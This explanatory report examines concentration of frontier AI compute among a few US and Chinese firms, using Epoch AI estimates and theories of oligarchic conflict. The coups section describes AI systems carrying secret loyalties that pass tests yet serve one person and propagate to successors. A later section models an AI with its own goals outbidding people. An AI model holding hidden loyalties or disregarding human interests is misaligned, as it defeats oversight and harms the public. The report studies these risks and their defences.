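# Conflict among the few actors who control frontier AI compute, and between them and those left out

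## Who holds frontier compute and who does not

Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that companies use to train and run AI models. A few companies, most of them American and some Chinese, own or rent most of the compute behind the most capable AI systems. They sell the use of those systems around the world and compete with one another for chips, customers and researchers. Political scientists have written a good deal about small ruling groups, whose members have to deal with each other and with a much larger number of people outside. Applying that work here requires knowing who belongs to the group. This is not always obvious, because often one company owns a chip, another uses it, and a government can decide how it is used.

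Chips also differ in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after Nvidia's H100 chip. In *AI Chip Users* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that produces many of the public estimates in this field, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The unit leaves out memory and software, so two fleets with the same H100e total can perform quite differently.

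Frontier models need so much compute partly because training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, over and over against an enormous body of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text, so doubling both the model and the text quadruples the compute. Developers also need compute beyond the final training run. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used about half of its 2025 compute for research and development and the rest for inference, the running of finished models for around a billion users. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A company that borrowed enough chips for one large run would therefore still lack the compute to work out what to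 train and to serve the finished model to customers.

### From lithography machines to models

Making and using an AI chip involves several industries, most of which have very few firms. El Español's *La carrera por la IA está en manos de muy pocos* gives the main figures from an OECD report on competition in AI infrastructure. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon and cost well over €150 million each. TSMC, in Taiwan, buys those machines and makes chips that other companies design. It has over 60% of the world market for contract chipmaking and close to 90% at the most advanced level. In 2024 its management said that 99% of AI accelerators were made with its technology.

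Among chip designers, Nvidia has an estimated 80% or more of the market for graphics processors (GPUs) in advanced computing, helped by its CUDA software, which customers find hard to leave. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design AI chips. Each chip needs high-bandwidth memory, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron together hold more than 60% of that market. Data-centre owners buy the finished chips, and developers run models on them.

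The narrowest points in this chain are in the Netherlands and Taiwan, outside the two countries that dominate AI. Economists and strategists call a step a chokepoint when a few actors control it and can close it to others. Controlling a chokepoint is different from holding compute. ASML trains no frontier models, and Epoch AI knows of no large fleet of chips that Nvidia owns and runs itself. Some countries also depend on the chain more than others. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

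Further down, the layers have begun to merge. Google designs its own chips, owns data centres, rents space in them to rivals and builds frontier models. According to El Español, the OECD worries that a company with a strong position in several layers can more easily refuse supply or tie one product to another, tactics that are less visible than raising prices.

### Owning, renting and directing

The company that uses frontier compute may not own it. At the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, Oracle reportedly buys all the computing equipment, and Crusoe and Blue Owl own or co-own the site. OpenAI uses the data centre but, as far as Epoch AI knows, has no ownership stake in it. Epoch lists the chips under Oracle in its ownership data and under OpenAI in its usage data.

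A government can have a say over chips it neither owns nor uses. In the Malaysian state of Johor, a company called DayOne runs two large data centres and gets 69% of its revenue from one customer, which ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* takes to be ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Under a US export rule of November 16, 2026, anyone who supplies chips to a data centre abroad needs an American licence if that centre gives Chinese companies access to more than roughly 760 H100s' worth of compute. The rule lets Washington direct compute legally, which means deciding who may use machines that belong to somebody else. How much that power matters depends on whether Washington enforces the rule, which ChinaTalk says is uncertain.

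### The owners and the users in numbers

Five American hyperscalers, the largest owners of cloud and data-centre capacity, own most of the world's AI compute: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that they held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e), around a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Its own TPU chips provided almost 4 million of those (confidence interval 3.1 to 4.5 million). Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world total, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers.

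Nobody publishes a register of AI chips, so these figures are estimates. Epoch AI divides chip vendors' revenue among buyers using analysts' estimates, Nvidia's remarks to investors and the buyers' capital spending. It says it uses the word "own" loosely, because a data centre may belong partly to outside investors or serve as collateral for a loan. The broad ranking is probably right, but differences of a percentage point or two between companies may not be real.

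Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five American developers with the most compute together used less than half. In September 2026, Epoch AI followed with estimates for each of the five.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (median, H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
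| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. The five developers' share of the world's running compute depends on how long new chips take to install. Vendors had sold roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If installation takes a quarter of a year, about 16 million were running, and the five developers used 38% of them. If it takes two quarters, only about 12 million were running, and they used 51%. Their share was therefore probably less than half, but this is uncertain. The rest of the world's compute includes what is used by smaller AI companies, by the systems that choose advertisements and posts on Meta's and Google's platforms, and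 to run open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

This picture is changing fast. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI works through what it calls a naive illustration: if OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, start with 20% between them and grow a third faster than the world does, they double their share in two and a half years and have about 80% within five. Long before that they would run into the limits of chip production. In the meantime they take capacity where they can find it. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, from its competitor xAI, along with part of the larger Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. (xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is now part of SpaceX, hence the name SpaceXAI in the table.)

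The total stock of compute was also much smaller at the end of 2025, the date of these shares, than it is today. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

### The United States and China

GZERO Media, a news outlet on world politics, repeats the common claim that the United States and China together control 90% of the world's AI computing power, but gives no source. The closest comparable figures are counts of large AI machines by country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) adds up the performance of the AI supercomputers in its dataset and breaks down the total by country. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an Epoch estimate of about 70% for the United States and 15% for China, or 85% together. Such counts include only the machines that researchers can find. The Federal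 Reserve (2026), which used Epoch's data on clusters, cautions that the Chinese figures cover only verified systems and are lower bounds.

Epoch AI's ownership count instead assigns compute to the company that owns it, wherever it is located, so a Microsoft data centre in Europe counts as Microsoft's. A third method uses customs records and domestic production to trace where chips end up. Using this method, Epoch estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself.

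The 90% figure is about right whichever way compute is counted, but the word "together" wrongly suggests that the United States and China have comparable amounts. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China on the customs figures. On the ownership figures, the five hyperscalers alone have nearly fourteen times as much as all Chinese companies. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* repeats a newer estimate of sixteen times.

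The 5% figure for Chinese ownership excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median would raise China's share to about 8%. The figure also excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, roughly a fifth of their supply in November 2026 by ChinaTalk's model. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, included domestic chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign clouds in its estimate of 4.6 million H100e for 2026, as ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports. That is several times what OpenAI used at the end of 2025, but all of China's companies have to share it.

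Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has 81,000 H100 equivalents running on 170 megawatts. That is 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that Epoch ranks as the world's largest. In its November 2026 analysis, Epoch identified Horinger's cooling equipment in satellite images, worked out how much heat it could remove, inferred the electrical power from that, and then estimated the chips from Huawei's sales. Epoch checked the result against the capacity of the site's substation and backup generators, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

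Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts, so Horinger has 18% of its power but only 7% of its compute. The Chinese site therefore has about 40% as much compute per megawatt. Epoch's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the 40% is rough, but it agrees with Xataka's report that the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis find Nvidia's newest chips about 2.5 times as efficient. China has the electricity but lacks chips and the memory they require. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

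80,000 Hours estimates that Chinese models are about six and a half months behind, not sixteen times behind. One reason the lag is not longer, according to the Institute for Progress, is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs to gain some of that model's ability at a fraction of the cost. A shortage of compute limits how many people a company can serve and how many experiments it can run more than it limits the quality of its best model.

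### How few is a few?

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of firms' squared market shares. With shares in per cent, a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. Under their 2023 guidelines, US antitrust agencies regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated and one between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated.

Epoch's figures for the end of 2025 allow an approximate calculation. If the world total is 20 million H100e, Google has 25%, Meta (2.3 million) 11.5%, the cloud company CoreWeave (852,000) 4.3% and xAI (550,000) 2.8%. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have the rest of the hyperscalers' 71%. Because the calculation depends on their individual shares, the table gives the lowest and highest values they could contribute if none of them is larger than Google.

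| Owner | Share (%) | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 25 | 625 |
| Meta | 11.5 | 132 |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle | 34.5 together | 397 to 715 |
| CoreWeave | 4.3 | 18 |
| xAI | 2.8 | 8 |
| Chinese companies | 5 together | 25 at most |
| Everyone else | 17 together | about 70 at most |
| Total | 100 | about 1,200 to 1,600 |

Ownership is moderately concentrated by company but extremely concentrated by country. The hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI are all American and together account for 78%. If all the unnamed owners were foreign, the index by country would be at least 78² + 5², or about 6,100. If they were all American, it would be 95² + 5², or about 9,050. The true figure is probably nearer the lower end, because projects that foreign governments support made up around 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025.

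Counting only the five leading American developers gives a third answer. Their shares of their combined 6.1 million H100e produce an index of about 2,200. Five equal firms would score 2,000, so this indicates that the developers hold nearly equal shares.

The number of actors who hold frontier compute depends on who is counting. An AI company looking for chips can choose among several providers that compete to rent them out. Those providers are all subject to one legal system, so a foreign government may count them as a single actor.

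### Insiders and excluded actors

Insiders are the companies and states that own frontier compute, rent it in bulk or can legally direct it. Excluded actors are the states, companies and groups that depend on insiders for access to frontier AI or are denied access by them. The hyperscalers and SpaceX are insiders because they own compute, and the US government is one because it has legal authority to direct it. Most other governments, nearly all other companies and the general public are excluded, including the many who use AI every day. Europe is mostly excluded. An Oxford University count, cited by GZERO Media, found 87 AI computing hubs run by American companies, 39 by Chinese companies and six by European ones. A French bank, for example, can buy access to the best models, but it depends on the seller and has little recourse if the seller changes the terms.

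ASML, TSMC and Nvidia don't fit well as either insiders or outsiders. They hold no frontier compute, but every insider needs them. It seems best to treat them as suppliers and to ask in each dispute which government can tell them whom to supply.

China belongs in both groups. Its companies own chips and develop models near the frontier, and its government steers the industry. Horinger, for example, is part of a state programme to move computing to the country's west. China is an insider in relation to its own citizens and to countries that adopt its technology. In relation to the United States, it is an excluded actor in the stronger sense, because Washington refuses to sell it the best chips even with conditions attached. Anyone writing about "the insiders" as one group needs to specify whether that includes China, because the answer often changes the conclusion.

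OpenAI and Anthropic are insiders because they rent compute on a larger scale than many companies own. Their position is still weaker than an owner's, because they get nearly all their compute from cloud companies, some of which, Google above all, build competing models. Oracle, in turn, depends on OpenAI, its largest cloud customer, which it would have trouble replacing. Anthropic has started to buy its own chips. According to Epoch AI, it ordered $21 billion of TPUs in late 2025 and early 2026, and deliveries planned for 2026 could give it 10–20% of that year's production. Anthropic will not have to rent these chips from Google, but it will still depend on its rival to design them.

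The Gulf states have money to invest in AI but no large fleets of chips of their own. Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI, which suggests how much the industry has come to rely on it. But an investor in a data centre does not decide who uses the machines. When Nvidia named the countries behind most of its sales to government-backed projects abroad, it listed Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom, and no Gulf state. President Macron of France has invited the Gulf states, along with India, Brazil and Canada, to pool computing power and investment so that they depend less on the two leaders. For now the Gulf states are excluded, but they can afford to become insiders by the definition above if they acquire large fleets of their own. They would still be running chips of mostly American design,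 under whatever export conditions Washington had set.

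## Why small ruling groups split and how they hold down outsiders

Aristotle wrote in the *Politics* that an oligarchy is in danger both from conflict among the oligarchs and from their conflict with the people. The political scientist Milan Svolik built a theory of dictatorship on the same two conflicts in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012). He calls the conflict between a dictator and the allies who help run the regime the power-sharing problem. He calls the conflict between those who rule and the far larger number they rule the control problem, a term that here does not refer to controlling AI systems. A quarrel between two AI companies, or between a company and its government, looks like a power-sharing problem. A country that cannot buy chips is in the position of the ruled in a control problem.

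Two features of dictatorship make both problems hard to solve. First, no independent authority can enforce a deal between a dictator and the generals, officials and party members who support the regime. A general who is promised a ministry and doesn't get it, for example, can't take the dictator to court. Second, either side can turn to violence if the deal breaks down.

### How dictators lose power

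Svolik studied the authoritarian leaders who held office for at least a day between 1946 and 2008 and lost it by nonconstitutional means, which excludes natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. There were 316 such leaders, and the record clearly shows how 303 of them lost office.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders removed the leader | 205 | 68 |
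| Popular uprising | 32 | 11 |
| Resignation under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10 |
| Assassination | 20 | 7 |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5 |

Svolik calls any removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers carried it out, so Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 counts as one. Coups remain the most common way for leaders to leave office even when those who lasted less than a year are excluded.

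These figures show who finally brought down each ruler, who may not have posed the greater threat. A regime may face few successful uprisings because it spends heavily on police and cheap bread. The count also stops before the Arab uprisings of 2011, and some cases belong partly in two rows, such as the fall of the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu. In December 1989 he called a rally in Bucharest, and the crowd of about 100,000 turned on him. He promised higher salaries, and when that failed he ordered the security forces to clear the square. Protests spread across the country, and within three days he was under arrest. He had tried the two usual ways of holding down outsiders, concessions and repression. Repression failed because the army, which was supposed to be on his side, stopped using force against the population.

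The two problems are connected because the people a ruler relies on to control the public are also best placed to remove the ruler.

Svolik attributes the high number of coups to shifts of power within a regime. A new dictator usually starts as the first among equals and would like more power at the allies' expense. The allies can deter this only by threatening to rebel, but a rebellion may fail, and those who joined it would then suffer terribly. They therefore tolerate some power grabs they would rather resist, and each successful one leaves them weaker when the next one comes. Svolik calls the regime a contested autocracy as long as the allies can credibly threaten to rebel. A few rulers gain enough power to become established autocrats, whom nobody in the inner circle can threaten. They tend to leave office for reasons other than a rebellion by allies, such as Stalin's stroke or the foreign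 invasion that removed Saddam Hussein.

Secrecy makes the problem worse, since allies may mistake an innocent move for a power grab or miss a real one. Politburos and ruling councils that meet regularly under fixed rules reduce this uncertainty, and Svolik credits them with much of the order in Chinese leadership politics after Deng Xiaoping's reforms. But they only help allies see what the leader is doing, not stop it. China abolished its presidential term limits in 2018, six years after Svolik's book came out, even though anyone who might have objected could see it happening.

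### Why three can be stable when two and four are not

Svolik's theory assumes a single ruler. The companies that hold frontier compute have none, so a model of a group with unequal members fits them better. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin published one in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). In their model, each member has a fixed amount of power, and any subgroup with more than half of the group's total power can expel the rest for good, without any real loss to itself. The remaining members share the spoils in proportion to their power, so everyone would prefer fewer partners. Members think ahead, but they can't make binding promises about what they will do later.

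In a group of two members with powers of 3 and 4, the stronger member expels the weaker one because 4 is more than half of the total power of 7.

If a member with a power of 5 joins, any two members can outvote the third. But if 3 and 4 expelled 5, 4 would then expel 3, so 3 refuses to take part. The other two plots fail for the same reason, since the stronger plotter would always expel the weaker one afterwards, and all three members stay. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin call such a group self-enforcing, meaning that no subgroup is both strong enough to expel the rest and itself stable.

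Then a fourth member arrives with a power of 10, which brings the total to 22. This member is by far the strongest but falls short of the majority of more than 11. Nobody will help, because in any smaller group the strongest member would hold more than half the power and could expel its partners. Even with 4 and 5 as partners, it would hold 10 out of 19. Members 3, 4 and 5 have 12 between them and already know that they are stable as a three, so they expel the strongest member.

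Strength can therefore be a liability, and a group's stability depends on its size. If the members have nearly equal power, groups of one, three, seven and fifteen are stable and the sizes in between are not. In a group of four, five or six, the three strongest members have more than half the power and can expel the others. In a group of seven, the three strongest don't have a majority, and the larger subgroups that do would themselves split.

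The five leading American developers together had 6.13 million H100e of compute in use in December 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimates. If power means compute in use, a majority needs a little over 3.06 million. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI together have 3.19 million. They are only just stable as a trio, because Google's 1.583 million is slightly less than the other two's combined 1.611 million. Other stable trios also have a majority, but this one has the least total compute and so gives each of its members the largest share. On these numbers, the three should expel OpenAI and Anthropic.

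This prediction is unreliable. If Google had 2% more compute, it could dominate Meta and SpaceXAI, so they would refuse to join it, and the predicted winners would become Google, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. Epoch's 90% interval for Google runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million, so we can't tell from the data which outcome to predict. SpaceX has also rented out an entire data centre to Anthropic, one of the two companies it was predicted to help expel.

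### What is different about AI companies

The coalition model fails here partly because the power of AI companies changes so fast. If the strongest member of the group with powers 3, 4 and 5 grows from 5 to 8, it has more than half of the total of 15 and can expel the other two. If the other two expect this growth, they have a reason to expel the strongest member early, though member 3 gains little by doing so, because member 4 would then expel member 3.

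Developers are adding chips quickly, and better algorithms multiply the effect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that compute for the largest training runs grows about 4.5 times a year and training efficiency 3 times, with perhaps another factor of 3 from improvements after training. Together, these amount to effective training compute growing more than thirtyfold a year. At thirtyfold growth, a developer six months ahead would have about 5.5 times the effective compute of each rival. Against four equal rivals, that is 58% of the total, enough to expel all of them in the model. In practice, an AI system trained with 5.5 times the compute is better but far less than 5.5 times as useful, and developers have led by several months without driving anyone out. Still, if small leads ever became decisive, a balance among equals could tip quickly.

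Courts that enforce contracts make it easier for members of a group to gang up on another member, but they also make it possible to depend on a rival. In the model, member 5 is safe only because 3 doesn't trust 4. If 4 could make an enforceable promise to keep 3 on, the two of them could expel 5. But without courts, it would be reckless for a developer to run its models in a competitor's data centre, since the competitor could switch them off when that would hurt most. An enforceable contract makes the arrangement an ordinary lease, under which the owner would owe damages for breaking it.

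The state decides which contracts the courts enforce. It will usually uphold a lease, but under American antitrust law it can punish competitors that agree to shut out another company. A group of AI companies with more than half of all compute cannot lawfully expel the rest, and if it tried, officials with no compute of their own could stop it. Companies can still ruin one another by competing, or buy one another if regulators allow it, but both usually take longer than a purge.

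No court has authority over the United States and China, and in that respect their relations are closer to the model of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin than relations between OpenAI and Google are. The model implies that a group of two unequal members is the least stable of all. But it also assumes that the stronger member can expel the weaker while losing almost nothing, and no state can do that to a rival with nuclear weapons.

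### When a ruler no longer needs allies

Rulers share power because nobody can command an army, collect taxes and run ministries alone. The people who do this work can refuse orders or carry them out badly. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check by doing the work itself. A small group, or even one person, could then seize a state without persuading thousands of others to cooperate.

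One way is for a leader to have AI systems that openly follow the leader's orders rather than the law. Somebody who helps build a system might also give it a secret loyalty, so that it behaves normally in tests and daily use but favours a particular person at critical moments. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. By the time an army used such systems, whoever planted the loyalty might be the only person who knew about it.

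A few people could also gain exclusive access to AI systems far better than anyone else's and use them for planning, persuasion or hacking. Concentrated compute contributes most directly to this danger, since only a few organisations can build such systems or run very many copies. Exclusive access already exists in a mild form because developers use their newest models before selling them. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect developers to keep more of their best systems in-house. A company gains most from AI by automating its own researchers, who are its scarcest staff. Their research produces better AI, which speeds up further research, so whoever is ahead can pull further ahead. A company that releases less also reveals less to its competitors, and outsiders might not notice how much power it had gained.

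These arguments are untested, because there has been no AI-enabled coup to check them against. 80,000 Hours notes that coups almost never occur in mature democracies and hopes that armies will be cautious about autonomous weapons. But a few battalions have sometimes taken a country by persuading the rest of the army to stay out of it, so conspirators with AI might need to replace only part of an army.

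Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train their systems to refuse to help with coups, let auditors look for secret loyalties, and give several independent bodies access to the strongest capabilities. If this training worked, an AI system could be harder to recruit for a coup than a soldier, who might join out of fear or to win a promotion. Whether AI systems make coups harder therefore depends heavily on who sets their rules and who checks that they follow them.

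In Svolik's terms, a ruler with loyal AI could move from contested to established autocracy very quickly, because he would no longer need his allies' support. The control problem would also get easier, since machines suppressing a protest wouldn't switch sides partway through, unlike the Romanian army. But the ruler would still need people to build and update the systems and run the data centres. A president who replaced generals with a company's AI would depend on the company and have to share power with it instead, at least until the state could do the company's work itself.

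The same reasoning applies inside a company. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs compare the boards and executives that company leaders rely on to the military leaders and senior officials around a head of state. Staff matter too. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, most of the employees threatened to leave unless he came back. Such a threat would be much weaker in a company where AI does most of the research.

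Stead and Hobbs use the term "extreme power concentration" only for cases where AI enables one actor or a small group to gain power, that actor or group uses the power to severely disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. 80,000 Hours sets the threshold at a small number of people making all of the important decisions about the future. A coup in a single country would usually be only a step toward meeting either standard.

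The present concentration of compute is far from meeting either condition. The hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute, but they operate under laws they did not write. No company earns as much as 1% of world output, according to 80,000 Hours, and over two billion people live in electoral democracies. The ownership figures are relevant mainly to the first condition. They provide little evidence about whether anyone could use the machines to disempower a majority, or for how long.

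### When elites no longer need workers

Rulers have needed the people they exclude from power as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they have had to offer them something in return. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million today. Governments also have a selfish reason to keep citizens healthy and educated, because they then produce more, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. 80,000 Hours worries that this reason would disappear if AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes.

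In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho argues that industrialisation uprooted so many people that governments feared socialist revolutions. They conceded pensions, unemployment insurance and public schooling and healthcare because of this fear and because they needed the public's labour. According to Carvalho, AI and humanoid robots could end the mutual dependence of capital and labour. Elites would then have an incentive to undo the reforms of the twentieth century and none to support a universal basic income. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, unlikely but bad enough to plan for.

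Oil states are the nearest thing to real evidence of how rulers treat people they don't depend on. Political scientists have found that governments which depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is, and several undemocratic Gulf monarchies share much of their oil money with citizens. So a government that doesn't need its people's labour may still treat them well, out of habit, conviction or fear of unrest. Citizens of a democracy also keep their votes when they lose their jobs. 80,000 Hours accepts that elections might continue but thinks they could lose much of their influence if AI changed the world greatly between elections, or if lobbying and misinformation distorted the vote.

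*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the argument. It models people and AI as two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources. Each party can count only on what it would have if they failed to agree. For people, this can be less than they had before AI, because an AI that didn't need them could outbid them for land and energy. People can therefore end up worse off than if AI had never existed, even under a peaceful agreement that both sides accept.

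The result depends largely on how independent the AI is, which Mohseni writes as θ. At θ = 0 the AI produces nothing without human help, and at θ = 1 it produces as much without people as with them. Human cooperation therefore adds a fraction 1 − θ of the AI's full output. If the AI doesn't care about people and they can't hurt it, that fraction is also the most it will give up to keep them cooperating. Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands. People then need only a tenth of the resources to live as well as before. A bargain can give them that tenth if θ is below 0.9, although the AI might use its bargaining power to give them less. If θ is above 0.9, no bargain can give them that much.

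Some economists and writers reply that people will always find work, since even a less capable worker is worth hiring for something. Mohseni answers that being useful isn't enough, because what people add must be worth more than the share they need, and they must also be hard to replace. If several identical groups can supply the same thing, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. Leverage then belongs to whoever controls a chokepoint, such as the supply of chips.

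Mohseni computes an example in which an elite of 5% of the population controls compute and its supply chain. The elite stays better off than before AI until θ reaches 0.92, even without any goodwill from the AI. Everyone else depends on goodwill at much lower values of θ. Mohseni measures goodwill on a scale from 0, for an AI that is indifferent to people, to 1, for an AI that cares about nothing else. To stay as well off as before, the rest of the population needs a goodwill value of 0.81 at θ = 0.5 and 0.96 at θ = 0.9.

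Mohseni attributes the gap to two assumptions. The elite has a bargaining weight of 0.35 and everyone else 0.15. If talks fail, the elite loses 20% of its earlier welfare and everyone else loses 80%. If everyone else had the elite's values for both, they would need no goodwill at θ = 0.5. The lower bargaining weight has some support elsewhere in the paper, because ordinary workers can replace one another. The difference in losses is plausible, since rich people have more to fall back on, but Mohseni assumes it. The example shows how an elite could do well while most people did badly. It doesn't show that this will happen, and the exact values of θ mean little outside the example.

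The AI in Mohseni's model has goals of its own. If AI remains a tool, the insiders who control it bargain in its place, and goodwill means how much they care about everyone else. The model then implies that excluded actors can count on good treatment only as long as insiders need them or can be hurt by them. After that, their treatment depends on the insiders' goodwill.

### Do rivals check one another or dominate together?

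Unlike authoritarian rulers, company leaders cannot imprison a director or stop an engineer from joining a competitor. Customers can leave, although it may be expensive. People who lose a power struggle at a company lose their jobs and often become rich, while those who lost one in Stalin's Politburo could be killed. With much less at stake, company insiders have less reason to strike first and more reason to put up with a rival. Svolik's count of coups is therefore no basis for predicting how often, or how badly, AI companies will fall out.

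His framework would fit better if the companies and the state grew together. Carvalho describes how this might happen. Governments compete with foreign rivals and badly want economic growth, so they exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies buy up more and more of the economy, and because their technology matters for security, they become partners of the security services. A few such giants in the United States and China could then cut a country off from essential software, which Carvalho likens to a national strike. The government would no longer be an independent referee over the companies, and a company that fell out with its partners would have few places to appeal.

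Analysts disagree about how reassuring it is that there are several of these companies and not one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* favours spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties within and across countries. If several groups have comparable systems, one can expose or resist another's attempt to take over. 80,000 Hours adds that most people who hold power have good reason to prevent its extreme concentration, since they would probably be among the losers. Competition for customers also gives ordinary people access to better models.

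Others expect the rivals to dominate everyone else together, even without conspiring. Mohseni considers several AIs that compete to work with people. Competition raises what people get, but only up to the value of what they contribute, which falls to zero as the AIs stop needing them. The same holds for companies. Two cloud providers that want a French bank's money will cut their prices to get it, but if neither has any use for the bank, their rivalry doesn't help it. On this view, several holders of AI could keep one another from becoming a dictator and still leave the public with no influence over any of them.

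The two sides are partly talking about different dangers. Rivalry protects best against a takeover by one company or one leader, which is the power-sharing problem. It protects outsiders from the insiders as a group only while the insiders compete for something outsiders have, such as money, work or votes. Rivalry can also hurt outsiders if each insider feels it must take land, electricity or political favours before a competitor does.

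The insiders currently depend heavily on outsiders, including paying customers, Dutch makers of lithography machines and Taiwanese chip factories. Carvalho's scenario of a few giants also requires a lead that is hard to close, and Chinese developers are only months behind. For now, the case that rivals act as a check is stronger. It would weaken if AI companies kept their best systems for internal use or came to earn most of their income from one another.

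## Disputes among the leading companies and with their government

The companies that hold frontier compute fight each other in court, in elections and over contracts. They also rent each other data centres, invest in each other and resell each other's products, which affects how far their disputes can go. One of them, Anthropic, is also in court against the US defence department.

### Rivals as landlords, investors and resellers

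Much of the evidence about these ties comes from the prospectus that Anthropic filed before its stock market listing in November 2026. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic compute, resell its Claude models and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Amazon and Google also own shares in Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* gives the terms of the Amazon and SpaceXAI contracts, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the others.

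| Supplier | Anthropic's spending commitment | Share of the total listed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | 26 |
| Google | $111 billion | 24 |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion, by April 2036 | 24 |
| Nscale and Lambda (smaller cloud companies) | up to $86 billion, to 2033 and 2034 | 19 |
| Microsoft | $31 billion | 7 |

These contracts total about $458 billion, four-fifths of which would go to companies that compete with Anthropic. The list is incomplete, since thezvi puts all of Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

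Anthropic will pay these suppliers at very different rates. The Amazon contract averages $11 billion a year over ten years. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI will charge about $3.1 billion a month once it has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That is $9.3 billion a quarter, more than half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. On these figures, SpaceXAI has the most immediate leverage over Anthropic, although Google and Amazon have much longer contracts.

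Ties like these restrain conflict because the supplier would share the damage. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by April 2026 and then promised up to $25 billion more, according to the investment site InterCapital. Amazon also earns a commission when customers buy Anthropic's services through its cloud. Sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds came to $2.16 billion in 2025, 47% of Anthropic's total, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), which draws on Reuters. The two companies kept about 16 cents of every dollar. If Amazon cut off Anthropic's chips to help its own models, it would lose money on its investment, along with rent for the chips and commissions on sales.

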